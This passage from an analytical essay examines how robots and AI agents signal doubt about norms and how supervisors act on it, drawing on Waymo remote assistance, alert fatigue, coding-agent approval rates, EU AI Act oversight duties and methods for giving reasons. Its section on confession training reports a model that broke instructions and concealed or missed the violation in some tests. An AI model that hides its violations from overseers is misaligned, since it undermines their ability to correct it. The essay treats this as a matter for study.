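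The interviews also mix two kinds of trust. When a robot can't recognise a puddle and stops to ask, people have a reason to trust its vision less, but also a reason to trust that it won't carry on when it is unsure. Both reactions would be correct, and a single question about trust can't separate them. The second kind matters more for norms, because the patient doesn't need a care robot that knows every rule of her family, provided that it stops when it reaches one it doesn't know.

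### Measuring better-placed trust in a robot's view of norms

None of these experiments shows whether a robot's signals of doubt about norms help people trust it at the right times. To test this, researchers would need cases with known right answers, a robot that is sometimes wrong, and participants who can either accept its judgement or check it. The researchers could then compare how often people accept correct and incorrect judgements, as in the table above, and repeat the test with a robot that is unsure about facts rather than norms.

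Participants would also need something at stake. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) describes an experiment on five strategies for calibrating trust in a small humanoid robot. Participants could win a chocolate, but were liable to lose it if they failed to guess correctly what the robot was presenting. The incentive is modest, but it gives people more reason to think about whether to believe a robot than a questionnaire about a trolley problem does.

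Establishing the right answers is harder. The patient can say what they personally permit, but the right answer about a disputed norm depends on who judges, as it does when someone checks a robot's calibration. Researchers could still test whether participants relied on the robot more when it correctly described how much people agree about the norm.

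## What supervisors do with a robot's doubts

When a robot signals doubt about an action, its supervisor can approve the action, correct it or stop it, as well as decide how far to trust or blame the robot. But the signal improves supervision only if she receives it in time, pays attention to it, judges the case better than the robot does and has the power to act. Nobody appears to have tested these conditions with a robot that is unsure about a norm. The closest evidence comes from driverless cars that ask remote staff for help, hospital alerts and software agents that ask for permission.

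### Answers that come too late

Driverless cars generally stop and request remote help when they are unsure what to do, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025). This works only if someone is free to answer. One Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm their choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog delayed some answers, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo doesn't say what the cars were unsure about. The uncertainty may have been about whether a light had failed or whether it was safe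 to cross, rather than about what the law required.

Staff numbers help explain the backlog. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each answer took 30 seconds, they could give 140 answers a minute. That is plenty when requests are spread out, but the queue would grow if 5% of the fleet, or 150 cars, sent a request every minute.

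Many doubts about norms could also arrive at once. If a care company changed its privacy rules overnight, hundreds of its robots might send in the same question. One answer could settle it for all of them, but only if the company's system identified the questions as the same. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, raised a related problem after the power cut. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and staff who deal with each car separately may struggle to work out which one has to move first.

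Looking at a scene and deciding what to do takes a person far longer than the connection delay, which companies prefer to talk about. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven US companies, found averages from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, though no study or federal standard establishes how much delay is dangerous when the remote worker only gives advice.

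A robot therefore needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires a truck to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. A care robot can usually delay reading out the medicine list without causing harm. Waiting is more likely to cause harm when a car is in the middle of a junction or a robot has an ambulance crew on the phone.

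After the power cut, Waymo gave its cars more information about outages so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". That is a good remedy if the information makes the cars' judgements more accurate. If a company merely lowered the confidence its cars need to proceed without requesting help, the queue of requests would shrink just as much, but the cars would make more mistakes.

### Warnings that people stop reading

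Supervisors may ignore a robot's signal even when it arrives in time. Hospital prescribing software, for example, warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. These alerts concern medical facts rather than norms, and many were irrelevant to the patient, so doctors were often right to override them.

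*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence of fatigue. Primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received during the same visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. A nurse could respond the same way to a care robot that messages her about every visitor, and would then give the message about the brother no more attention than the one about the postman.

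Senator Markey's office asked seven driverless car companies how often their cars request help, which would show how heavy their supervisors' workload is, but all seven refused to say. In a letter the senator published, May Mobility argued that such figures change quickly, aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. The companies were more willing to describe how they keep staff alert. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts and must leave their desks during breaks, and the company limits their use of personal devices at work. May Mobility asks its staff before every shift whether they are well rested and sober. These measures reduce tiredness but not the number of unnecessary requests staff receive from the cars.

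### Routine approval of software agents

Developers of software agents have published more figures. These agents write code or operate a computer but have no body, so the evidence only partly applies to robots. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks its user for permission before it runs many kinds of command. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of these requests.

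A 93% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests and 20 of them deserve a refusal. At that rate, users refuse 70. Those 70 could include all 20 bad requests or none of them, and only checking individual cases would show which. But when nearly every request deserves approval, users learn to expect that, and reading each request carefully seldom makes a difference.

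Many users stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That can work for code, which a user can often inspect and undo, but it would be a poor way to supervise a care robot, because the robot can't take back information it has disclosed.

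Permission requests also differ from expressions of doubt, because a fixed rule triggers them whether or not the agent is uncertain. Claude Code sometimes also stops on its own, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. So most of these questions were about what the user wanted or how to do the job, and few were about whether an action was allowed.

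A robot that asked only when it was unsure would send fewer requests, and a larger share of them would deserve a "no". Its supervisor would then have better reason to read them, but she would no longer see the cases in which the robot was confident and wrong.

### A wrong answer at a school bus

A supervisor who reads a robot's question may still answer it wrongly. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, confirmed one such case in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026.

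1. A school bus heading west stopped to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped in this situation.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, the first vehicle to do so. Three other cars then drove past the bus.
3. The Waymo car asked a remote worker, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus. The worker, who was in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No".
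5. The Waymo car drove on and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, so the reason the worker answered "No" is unknown.

The car asked whether the bus's signals were on, a factual question whose answer determined the car's legal duty. Nothing suggests that the car was unsure what Texas law requires when a bus has its signals on. The wrong answer turned a lawful stop into a violation.

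A robot should combine an answer with its own evidence and not simply replace one with the other. Suppose, as an illustration, that the car was 90% sure the signals were active, and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If the worker's mistakes are unrelated to the car's, a "No" should lower the car's confidence that the signals are active to

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32.

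Even after a "No" from a reliable worker, there would be about a one-in-three chance that children were boarding behind active signals, so the car should stay where it is and ask again. If the car had started out 50% confident that children were boarding, the same answer would have lowered its confidence to 5%. The supervisor's judgement therefore matters most when the robot has little evidence of its own. If the robot tells her how sure it already is, she has a reason to check again.

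The wording of the question also matters. The prompt in Austin didn't mention that a "No" would send the car past the bus. A question such as "I have stopped for a school bus. Can you confirm that its signals are off and I may pass?" would have reminded the worker that the answer decided whether the car passed the bus. Nobody has tested whether such wording would reduce mistakes.

Who can judge better than the robot depends on the kind of doubt. Anyone with a clear picture can see whether a school bus's stop arm is out. It is harder to know what a particular state's law requires, and Markey's office found that half of Waymo's remote workers are abroad and need only a local driving licence. When the care robot is unsure what the patient meant by "you may tell my husband", a remote worker may have no advantage over the robot, but the patient can explain what they meant.

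### What a supervisor can stop

Waymo's remote workers don't watch the cars continuously. They answer questions that the cars send, so they have no chance to object to an action that a car is sure about. When they do give advice, the car may use or reject it.

A 2025 software fault shows what this can lead to. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 software update changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour, some calculated that they were in the way and should move. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between late September and mid-November.

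Here the norm against passing a stopped school bus conflicted with the norm against blocking it. The cars resolved the conflict wrongly, and the recall report doesn't mention any question to remote staff. Even good supervisors could not have corrected a decision that the cars did not refer to them.

In November 2025, Waymo finished installing a fix that stops its cars from prioritizing the duty to get out of the way. The Austin case happened two months later, and the fix couldn't have prevented it if the car moved because the worker had told it the signals were off. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the regulator has since opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the violations it knows of happened after the fix. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received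 no citations since March 2026.

A supervisor's correct answer helps only if the robot follows it. Companies differ in how much power they give remote staff. Tesla's staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, while Aurora's can only advise. May Mobility's staff can suggest driving choices or approve a choice the car proposes outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Of these powers, that approval comes closest to granting permission. All seven companies assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey argues in his report that the Austin case casts doubt on this, since the car followed a wrong answer and made an illegal manoeuvre.

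A robot that may reject advice is safer when the advice is wrong, but it could also overrule a supervisor who rightly tells it to stop. Designers could have the robot treat "go ahead" as evidence to weigh against its own, but obey a "stop" from someone with authority wherever stopping is safe. The care robot would then hesitate if a temporary carer told it to read out the medicine list, but would fall silent at once if she told it not to. This gives the supervisor the control assumed in the off-switch game.

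### Reports after the action

A supervisor who had no chance to stop an action can still learn from it. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" after each answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes where the model was unsure or the instructions were ambiguous.

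The training rewards the confession only for honesty. Nothing the model admits there lowers the reward for its main answer, so it has no incentive to hide a failure. In tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure includes cases in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it concealed or overlooked must be higher.

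This evidence is also about software, and it covers instructions more than community norms. But the reports cover both compliance and uncertainty, which makes them the closest existing equivalent to a robot telling its supervisor, "I did this, and I was not sure that I was allowed to." They can't reveal that a robot violated a norm it never noticed, because the robot would honestly report that it had complied.

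A nurse could read such reports once a day, instead of answering a message every hour, and look for patterns, such as a robot that is repeatedly unsure about relatives.

### Blame that falls on the supervisor

A supervisor who has been warned by a robot may take the blame for what it does next, even if she had little control over it. Madeleine Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb moral and legal responsibility in a similar way, but this protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public accounts stressed the operators' errors more than the design of the systems around them.

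The worker in Novi is in this kind of position. The car determined when to ask, what to ask and how to use the answer, while the worker supplied one word. Markey's office asks whether the worker held a US driving licence before it asks why the car followed the unsafe guidance. Company records can also draw attention to the worker. Aurora records every remote session and links it to the worker's user identification, so an investigator can easily find out who gave an answer. Interiano adds that Aurora also examines how errors happen and may change its tools or procedures in response, an approach that follows from Elish's argument.

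A care-home robot that signals doubt could shift blame onto its supervisor without anyone intending it. Suppose it messages the night nurse, "A visitor is asking about Mrs Hill's medicines and permission is unclear", waits ten seconds and then reads the visitor the list. The nurse is with another patient and sees the message fifteen minutes later. The log shows that the robot warned her and that she did not object, and a manufacturer could cite it in court even though she had no real chance to decide.

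The best reply is that the ten-second limit was at fault, not the warning. If the robot had said nothing, the visitor would still have heard the list, and the nurse would have known even less. A robot that signals doubt should therefore give its supervisor the authority to stop the action and enough time to do so. The robot must treat silence as a "no", or at least as no answer, and the supervisor must be able to reply "I can't tell" without the robot going ahead. The log should record what the supervisor could see, how long she had and how confident the robot was, so that anyone who judges her later can judge the robot and its maker as well.

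Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, similarly argues that the question is whether a robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. He had earlier blamed the San Francisco backlog on an "operational management failure", which places responsibility with the company that decided how its cars and staff would work together.

Supervisors need time and authority to act on a robot's doubts, and both cost money. A company that gives supervisors enough time to consider each warning must hire more of them or build robots that ask less often. If it does neither, supervisors will be too rushed to assess the warnings, which will mostly serve as a record of who was on duty.

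### Sorting violations by type

Supervisors also have to decide how to respond once a robot has broken a norm. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a procedure for this, which they presented at AAMAS 2026, a conference on systems of interacting agents. They argue that detecting a violation is not enough, because an agent may have a good reason for it. They distinguish four types of intentional violation from unintentional ones and give each its own response:

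| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Penalise it and check whether monitoring needs to improve |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Record the violation but waive or reduce the penalty |
| Civil disobedience | Users openly post banned images that help women detect breast cancer | Penalise it and log it as a call to change the rule |
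| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that he can afford the fines | Penalise it and ignore it when reviewing the rule |
| Unintentional violation | An agent didn't know that a norm applied | Respond more mildly and make the norm clearer |

After someone observes an act, a monitor works out which norms applied and whether the agent broke any. If the agent broke none, the monitor records the act as obedient and closes the case. If the agent's reasons are missing or inconsistent, the case goes to triage, which tries to establish the reasons. The system then checks any reason the agent offered against the evidence, assigns the violation to exactly one type and sends it to the matching response. A violation that fits no other type counts as direct, so an agent can't escape a penalty with a claim that fails the check.

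Slavkovik and colleagues mention normative uncertainty only briefly, as some researchers' term for excuses about what a norm covers. Their procedure sorts acts after they have happened, so it doesn't separately account for doubts a robot declares beforehand. Suppose the care robot reports being 60% sure that it may tell the patient's brother about her medicines, and then tells him. If the patient turns out not to mind, the monitor classifies the act as obedient and nobody follows up the doubt. A supervisor would want to know about the doubt, because the robot was guessing and may guess wrong next time.

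If the patient minds, the robot could offer its doubt as an excuse. If the excuse were accepted, the violation would count as unintentional and receive the milder response. But that category is meant for innocent ignorance, and the robot knew about the norm and knew that it might be breaking it. As with blame, the excuse should fail if the robot could have asked the patient first. It should succeed if an emergency left the robot no better option, in which case the robot might even have a justification.

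A declared doubt would therefore fit best as evidence in the case record, with a time stamp to prove that it came before the act. The procedure already opens a record for every observed act, including obedient ones, so this would be a small change. Supervisors could also send repeated doubts about the same rule to whoever wrote it, since a rule that confuses many robots probably needs rewriting.

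If supervisors responded more mildly whenever a robot declared doubt, a manufacturer could make its robots declare doubt before every action. Supervisors would have to guard against this, and comparing a robot's stated confidence with its record would expose it. A robot that reports 60% confidence but is right 99% of the time is overstating its doubt.

Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested their design. It assumes that the institution classifying violations never makes mistakes. They leave the right to contest that institution's decisions to future work, even though a robot's doubts are likely to concern exactly the cases that people would contest.

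### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to supply some of what good supervision needs. This category covers listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI in certain regulated products. A care robot could qualify if, for example, it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployers, the organisations that use it professionally, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, describe foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and explain the measures for human oversight.

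Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. As far as appropriate, these people must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which answers part of Elish's objection. None of these articles specifies how much time a supervisor must have to decide.

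These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A care robot that counts as a medical device would therefore have until 2028.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 mentions doubt about norms or requires a system to announce its confidence before it acts, but they may still cover some of that doubt indirectly. Privacy is a fundamental right in the EU, so a provider who knows that its robot often misjudges who is allowed to hear about a patient's medicines would probably have to say so in the instructions. The robot could help a supervisor interpret its actions by warning them when it is unsure in a particular case, but the provider could choose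 another method. Doubt about whether to knock on a bedroom door or wait in a queue would seldom threaten health, safety or a fundamental right, so it would mostly fall outside both articles.

The Act's oversight duties largely exclude driverless cars too, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval. A patient who buys a care robot for her own home is not a deployer, since the Act excludes personal use. The provider must still build in the means of oversight, but Article 26 doesn't require anyone to ensure that she has the training or time to use them.

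## Whether a robot must give reasons for its doubt

If a care robot tells a night nurse only that "permission is unclear", she can't tell whether to check who the visitor is, ring the patient or look up the clinic's rules. With a reason, she would know where to start. But reasons take time to produce, and a robot may be unable to identify why it is unsure, or may give a reason unrelated to its doubt.

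### Cause, considerations and justification

When a man at the door asks about the patient's medicines, the care robot could offer him three different things:

- the cause of its doubt, which is whatever stops it from settling the question: "I do not know whether you are her husband."
- the considerations on each side: "She has said that her husband may know. She has not said that anyone else may."
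- a justification for what it does in the meantime: "I will keep the list private for now, because I can read it to you later but I can't take it back."

If the robot explains why it is unsure, the man learns what would help, such as showing some identification or calling his wife. He wouldn't know this if the robot said only "I am 70% sure that I may tell you".

Two robots can both be about 70% sure that an action is permitted but have different doubts. Suppose a robot may tell a man the doses only if he is the husband and his wife's permission covers doses. One robot is 74% sure from his face that he is the husband and 95% sure that her permission covers doses, while the other has these two figures reversed. If the two doubts are independent, each robot is 0.74 × 0.95, or about 70%, sure that it may tell him. When the man shows his passport, the first robot's confidence rises to 95%, but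 the second's rises only to 74%, because its larger doubt is about what his wife meant and it needs to hear from her.

The robot's considerations matter more to someone who has to decide the case, such as a supervisor, while its justification matters more to someone who has to live with the result. A robot that has reached no verdict can still justify its conduct honestly, as the care robot does when it points out that it can't take the information back. In the refusals that Hanson and colleagues studied, by contrast, the robot was certain that the request was wrong.

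### Who is owed a reason

If there is a duty to give reasons, it falls on the people who build and run the robot. One argument for such a duty is that a listener can correct a mistake only if he knows what it is. For example, a robot might doubt that a man asking about a patient is her husband because its records give her maiden name. If it tells him why it doubts him, he can quickly correct the record. Otherwise he may argue that husbands are entitled to the information, which the robot never doubted.

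People also need to know a robot's reasons before they can contest the norms it follows. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. If the robot has learned that rescuing a drowning person takes priority over not pushing anyone into the water, it may push someone off the bridge to reach the drowning person. Dargasz considers this arguably sound moral reasoning. Many people would disagree, but they can object to the robot's priorities only if they know about them. An onlooker who hears no reason might think the robot had malfunctioned.

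A reason can also show whether the doubt is about facts or values. A husband who hears a robot say "I am not sure I should tell you" may suspect that his wife has been keeping secrets from him, but he would not suspect this if it said "The hall is too dark for me to recognise you." *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding* and the system by Yuan and colleagues separate some kinds of doubt, but neither isolates doubt about what is allowed.

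These arguments most clearly support a duty to give reasons when the robot's doubt keeps someone from something he has a claim to. The husband has his wife's permission, so the robot is wrongly keeping him waiting. A curious neighbour has no such claim, and the patient's privacy is a good reason to tell the neighbour nothing.

### Extracting reasons from a moral judgement

In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney show how a robot can compute the reasons for its moral judgments. They use HERA, software for ethical reasoning in robots such as Immanuel, the robotic head from the footbridge experiment. HERA describes a situation by listing the possible actions, what each one causes and how good or bad the results are. It represents an ethical principle as a logical formula, and an action is permissible under that principle if the formula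 is true of the situation.

In their main example, a trolley will kill one person unless a bystander pulls a lever, which would send it towards someone else. A "do no harm" principle permits an action if it causes nothing bad. HERA treats doing nothing as causing nothing, so the principle permits leaving the lever alone and forbids pulling it.

HERA could explain this by reciting the whole formula, but formulas grow quickly as situations become more complex. It therefore looks for something shorter:

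- A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the judgement. One example is that leaving the lever alone does not cause the first person's death, and that the second person's survival is not bad.
- A necessary reason is a fact without which the judgement would have been different. Here, one is that leaving the lever alone does not cause the first person's death.

The most concise explanation is a necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one. HERA can then explain that leaving the lever alone is permissible because it does not cause the first person's death.

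Let φ be the logical formula for "permissible". A sufficient reason is a list of facts joined by "and" that entails φ, where no shorter part of the list entails φ. A necessary reason is a list of facts joined by "or" that φ entails, where φ does not entail any shorter part of the list.

The same method works for the care robot. Let H mean that the visitor is the husband, M that he is asking about medicines, and A that the patient agrees now. The house rule might be

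permitted = (H and M) or A.

If the robot knows that H and M are true and A is false, "H and M" is a sufficient reason for telling him. Each is also necessary, since the answer would change if either were false.

Lindner and Möllney extract reasons only for judgements that HERA has already reached, but a similar search could find the cause of a doubt. If the robot knows M but neither H nor A, the rule doesn't determine whether it may tell him. The robot can then look for the smallest missing fact that would make telling him permitted. Either H or A would be enough, so the robot can explain its doubt without a percentage by saying, "I can tell you if you show me that you are her husband, or if she agrees."

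The method has trouble when an action is wrong for more than one reason. If pulling the lever would kill two people, each death is enough to forbid it, so removing one death would not change the judgement. No necessary reason is then part of a sufficient one, and HERA has to use longer explanations. A care robot should also give longer explanations in such cases. If a man who isn't the husband asks about the patient's bank account, and the robot objects only to the topic, he may ask about her medicines instead and be refused again.

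Lindner and Möllney also acknowledge that HERA doesn't account for what the listener already knows, so someone unfamiliar with the principle may not see why a fact counts as a reason. They add that a reason based on a principle can be the wrong sort of reason. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Michael Stocker, someone visits a friend in hospital. Telling the friend "I visit you because visiting is not bad" would be strange, because the friend would expect to hear that the visitor cares.

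### Reasons that a robot learns from criticism

The delivery robot on the bridge follows a design from *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024). It stores rules that link facts to obligations. For example, if someone is on the bridge, the robot should wait, and if someone is drowning, it should rescue them. It can also rank the rules. Before each step, a filter removes any action that conflicts with the obligations that prevail.

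If one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge, the robot can't both wait and attempt a rescue. If it hasn't learned which norm takes priority, it finds two consistent sets of obligations and picks one at random. The robot doesn't express this normative uncertainty. Because it picks again at every step, it could set off towards the drowning person and then stop, and an onlooker might mistake this for deliberation.

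The robot already has the information it needs to disclose its doubt. It could give both the considerations and the cause of its doubt by saying, "Someone is drowning and someone is on the bridge, and I have not learned which comes first."

People can also give reasons to the robot. In the design by Baum and colleagues, a "moral judge" who observes a wrong action tells the robot what it should have done and why, such as "rescue, because someone was drowning". The robot adds this rule if it is new and ranks it above the rules it had just followed, so it attempts the rescue next time.

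This makes the robot easy to correct, but a single criticism is too little evidence to move it from a random choice to a fixed ranking. Pepper had the same problem when a single "yes" gave it an interval with no uncertainty. If a second person then criticised the rescue, the robot would have to rank each rule above the other, which is impossible. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

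Dargasz built the first working version and tested it in simulated bridge worlds, where the robot learned its rules from feedback and followed them. The judge was a program with fixed rules, so the tests don't show how the robot would cope with a family whose members disagree.

Baum and colleagues call an action "justified" if the agent's own reasons support it, and "justifiable" if the reasons that really apply do. If a robot has learned a bad rule, its action can be justified in this sense every time it follows the rule. People can discover the bad rule more easily if the robot states it.

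### Doubts that a robot can't explain

HERA and the bridge robot reason with explicit rules, but many robots don't. KnowNo, the language-model planner described earlier, can detect that several options score well enough that it should ask a question, without identifying why they score well. If the law or a company's policy required a reason for every doubt, the designers of such a robot would have to suppress the doubts it couldn't explain or let it invent reasons. A duty to give reasons should therefore allow the answer "I don't know why I am unsure."

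A robot also shouldn't delay a warning until it can explain it. If a robot is about to help a patient undress and becomes unsure whether her nephew should be in the room, it should stop and say so before it works out which norm of modesty applies. HERA explains the simple trolley judgement quickly, but finding the reasons under the principle of double effect, which treats intended harm differently from harm that is a side effect, took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

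The reason a robot gives may not be what caused its doubt. Mazzola and colleagues warned that a language model can write a plausible explanation after the fact. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. A reason can justify the robot's waiting even if it didn't cause it. For example, a robot can't take back a disclosure, which is a good reason to wait whatever went on in its software. But if the robot mentions the dark hallway when its real doubt is about the doses, the husband will turn on the light without resolving the doubt. Even a sound justification is a poor guide to the robot's future behaviour if it played no part in the decision.

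HERA largely avoids this problem because it takes its reasons from the formula that produced the judgement. For other robots, designers could test the stated cause by changing it. If the robot says it can't see the man's face, they can turn on the light and check whether its confidence rises.

*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes a similar test for moral behaviour. Researchers increase how much an agent must give up to perform a morally relevant act, such as helping, and a morally irrelevant one, and compare how much its behaviour changes. An agent that helps for moral reasons should be less sensitive to how much it gives up by helping. The paper tests trained agents only on helping and draws no conclusion about their motives, because an agent that keeps helping may just be inflexible about everything. A test of stated doubts needs the same safeguard, so designers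 should also change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the man's coat, and check that the robot's confidence stays the same.

Reasons can also reveal private information. If the robot tells the patient's brother, "She has given permission only to her husband", he learns that she left him out. The robot could tell him that it needs her agreement and give the full reason only to her or her supervisor.

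### Stated confidence against observations

The best direct comparison between expressing doubt as a number and giving a reason for it concerns doubt about facts. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, recruited 160 people online and analysed data from 140. Each participant worked with a simulated robot on three missions to search a town of eight buildings. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant chose whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear took time, but participants who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation and had to restart the mission.

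One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen. Within each version, some participants heard only the robot's verdict. Others also heard its confidence, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", and a third group heard what its sensors had detected. These were the averages for the robot with the faulty camera:

| What the robot added to its verdict | Correct decisions | Missions completed | Trust (1–7) | Sense of understanding the robot (1–7) |
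|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its confidence | 91.9% | 97.1% | 6.15 | 5.51 |
| Its observations | 87.0% | 93.7% | 6.07 | 5.71 |
| Nothing | 71.9% | 52.2% | 4.31 | 3.66 |

The faulty robot was wrong about one time in six, so a person who always followed it would have been right about 83% of the time. Participants who heard only the verdict did worse than that, because they often doubted the robot when it was right. Participants who got either kind of extra information did better than they would have by always following the robot. When the robot was always right, the extra information made no significant difference.

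Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between telling people the robot's confidence and telling them its observations. But with the faulty robot, these groups had only 19 and 18 members, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. A confidence percentage was apparently enough to help people decide when to rely on the robot.

Participants who heard percentages felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, although the percentages revealed nothing about the camera and so couldn't show them what was wrong. Those who heard observations could notice that the camera had reported no gunmen while the microphone picked up hostile voices. Wang and colleagues find the first group's sense of understanding concerning, but they didn't test what either group knew.

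The study probably understates the value of reasons when the doubt is about a norm. Participants didn't need to know why the robot was unsure, because protective gear worked whatever it had missed. The man at the patient's door has no single precaution that works for every doubt, so he needs the reason to know whether to find his passport or fetch his wife. Participants also learned whether the robot had been right as soon as they entered a building, which helped them judge how far to trust a figure like "78%".

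### Justifications after a broken norm

In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, Phillips and Malle (2025) ran three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, in which a robot faced conflicting norms and broke one to follow the other. They compared explanations, which give the robot's reasons for acting, with justifications, which also name the norms and values that the action upheld.

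Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations did, even among people who thought it had made the wrong choice. Phillips and Malle conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular violation and still believe it can generally make trustworthy decisions.

When the care robot withholds the medicine list, it could tell the patient's daughter, "I have no record of your mother's permission", or "Your mother has the right to decide who hears about her health." Phillips and Malle's experiments suggest that the second reply, which names a value, may preserve more trust. But the robots they studied had already broken a norm, so the results may not apply to a robot that is still unsure which norm should prevail.

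Their finding also gives designers a reason for caution. If a justification regains the trust of people who disagree with the robot, an invented one might do so too. Greater trust is an improvement only if the robot actually considers the values it names.

### A signal at once and reasons later

A middle view is that a robot should signal its doubt immediately and give reasons only when someone asks or when the stakes are high. This allows quick warnings and spares people explanations they don't want. It also fits a researcher named Zhang's suggestion, in PsyPost's *new research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, that people may expect clear explanations from a chatbot when the stakes are high. But this view has some problems in the care robot's cases.

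A robot that already knows why it is in doubt should give the reason without waiting to be asked. "I do not know whether you are her husband" takes no longer to say than "I am 70% sure that I may tell you", and it saves the man from having to ask why. The robot should leave out the reason only if it hasn't found one yet or if giving it would reveal something private.

A long explanation can be unhelpful when the stakes are high. If the neighbour has an ambulance crew on the phone, the robot should say "I don't have her permission to share this" and get an answer from someone with authority, or act if nobody is available. A full account of confidentiality and the duty to help can wait until the crew has left. These considerations are worth volunteering when the person deciding has time to use them, such as when a supervisor reviews a request that can wait until morning.

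Giving reasons only on request also fails people who aren't there to ask. When a patient asks the robot to read out her sister's diagnosis, the sister doesn't know that the robot had doubts. The robot should record its reasons as well as how confident it was, so that the sister or a supervisor can examine them later.

With these changes, the middle view is still defensible. The robot signals its doubt at once and includes the cause if it can. It gives the considerations to whoever has to decide, and it keeps the justification available for anyone the outcome affects.

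### Whether a machine's moral words carry weight

The philosopher Robert Sparrow would object that a robot has no standing to give moral reasons. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021), he imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam lets his father die, the father's organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that predicts what a panel of ethics experts would advise, follows its answer and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks this is foolish, although using an app to calculate mortgage interest would be sensible.

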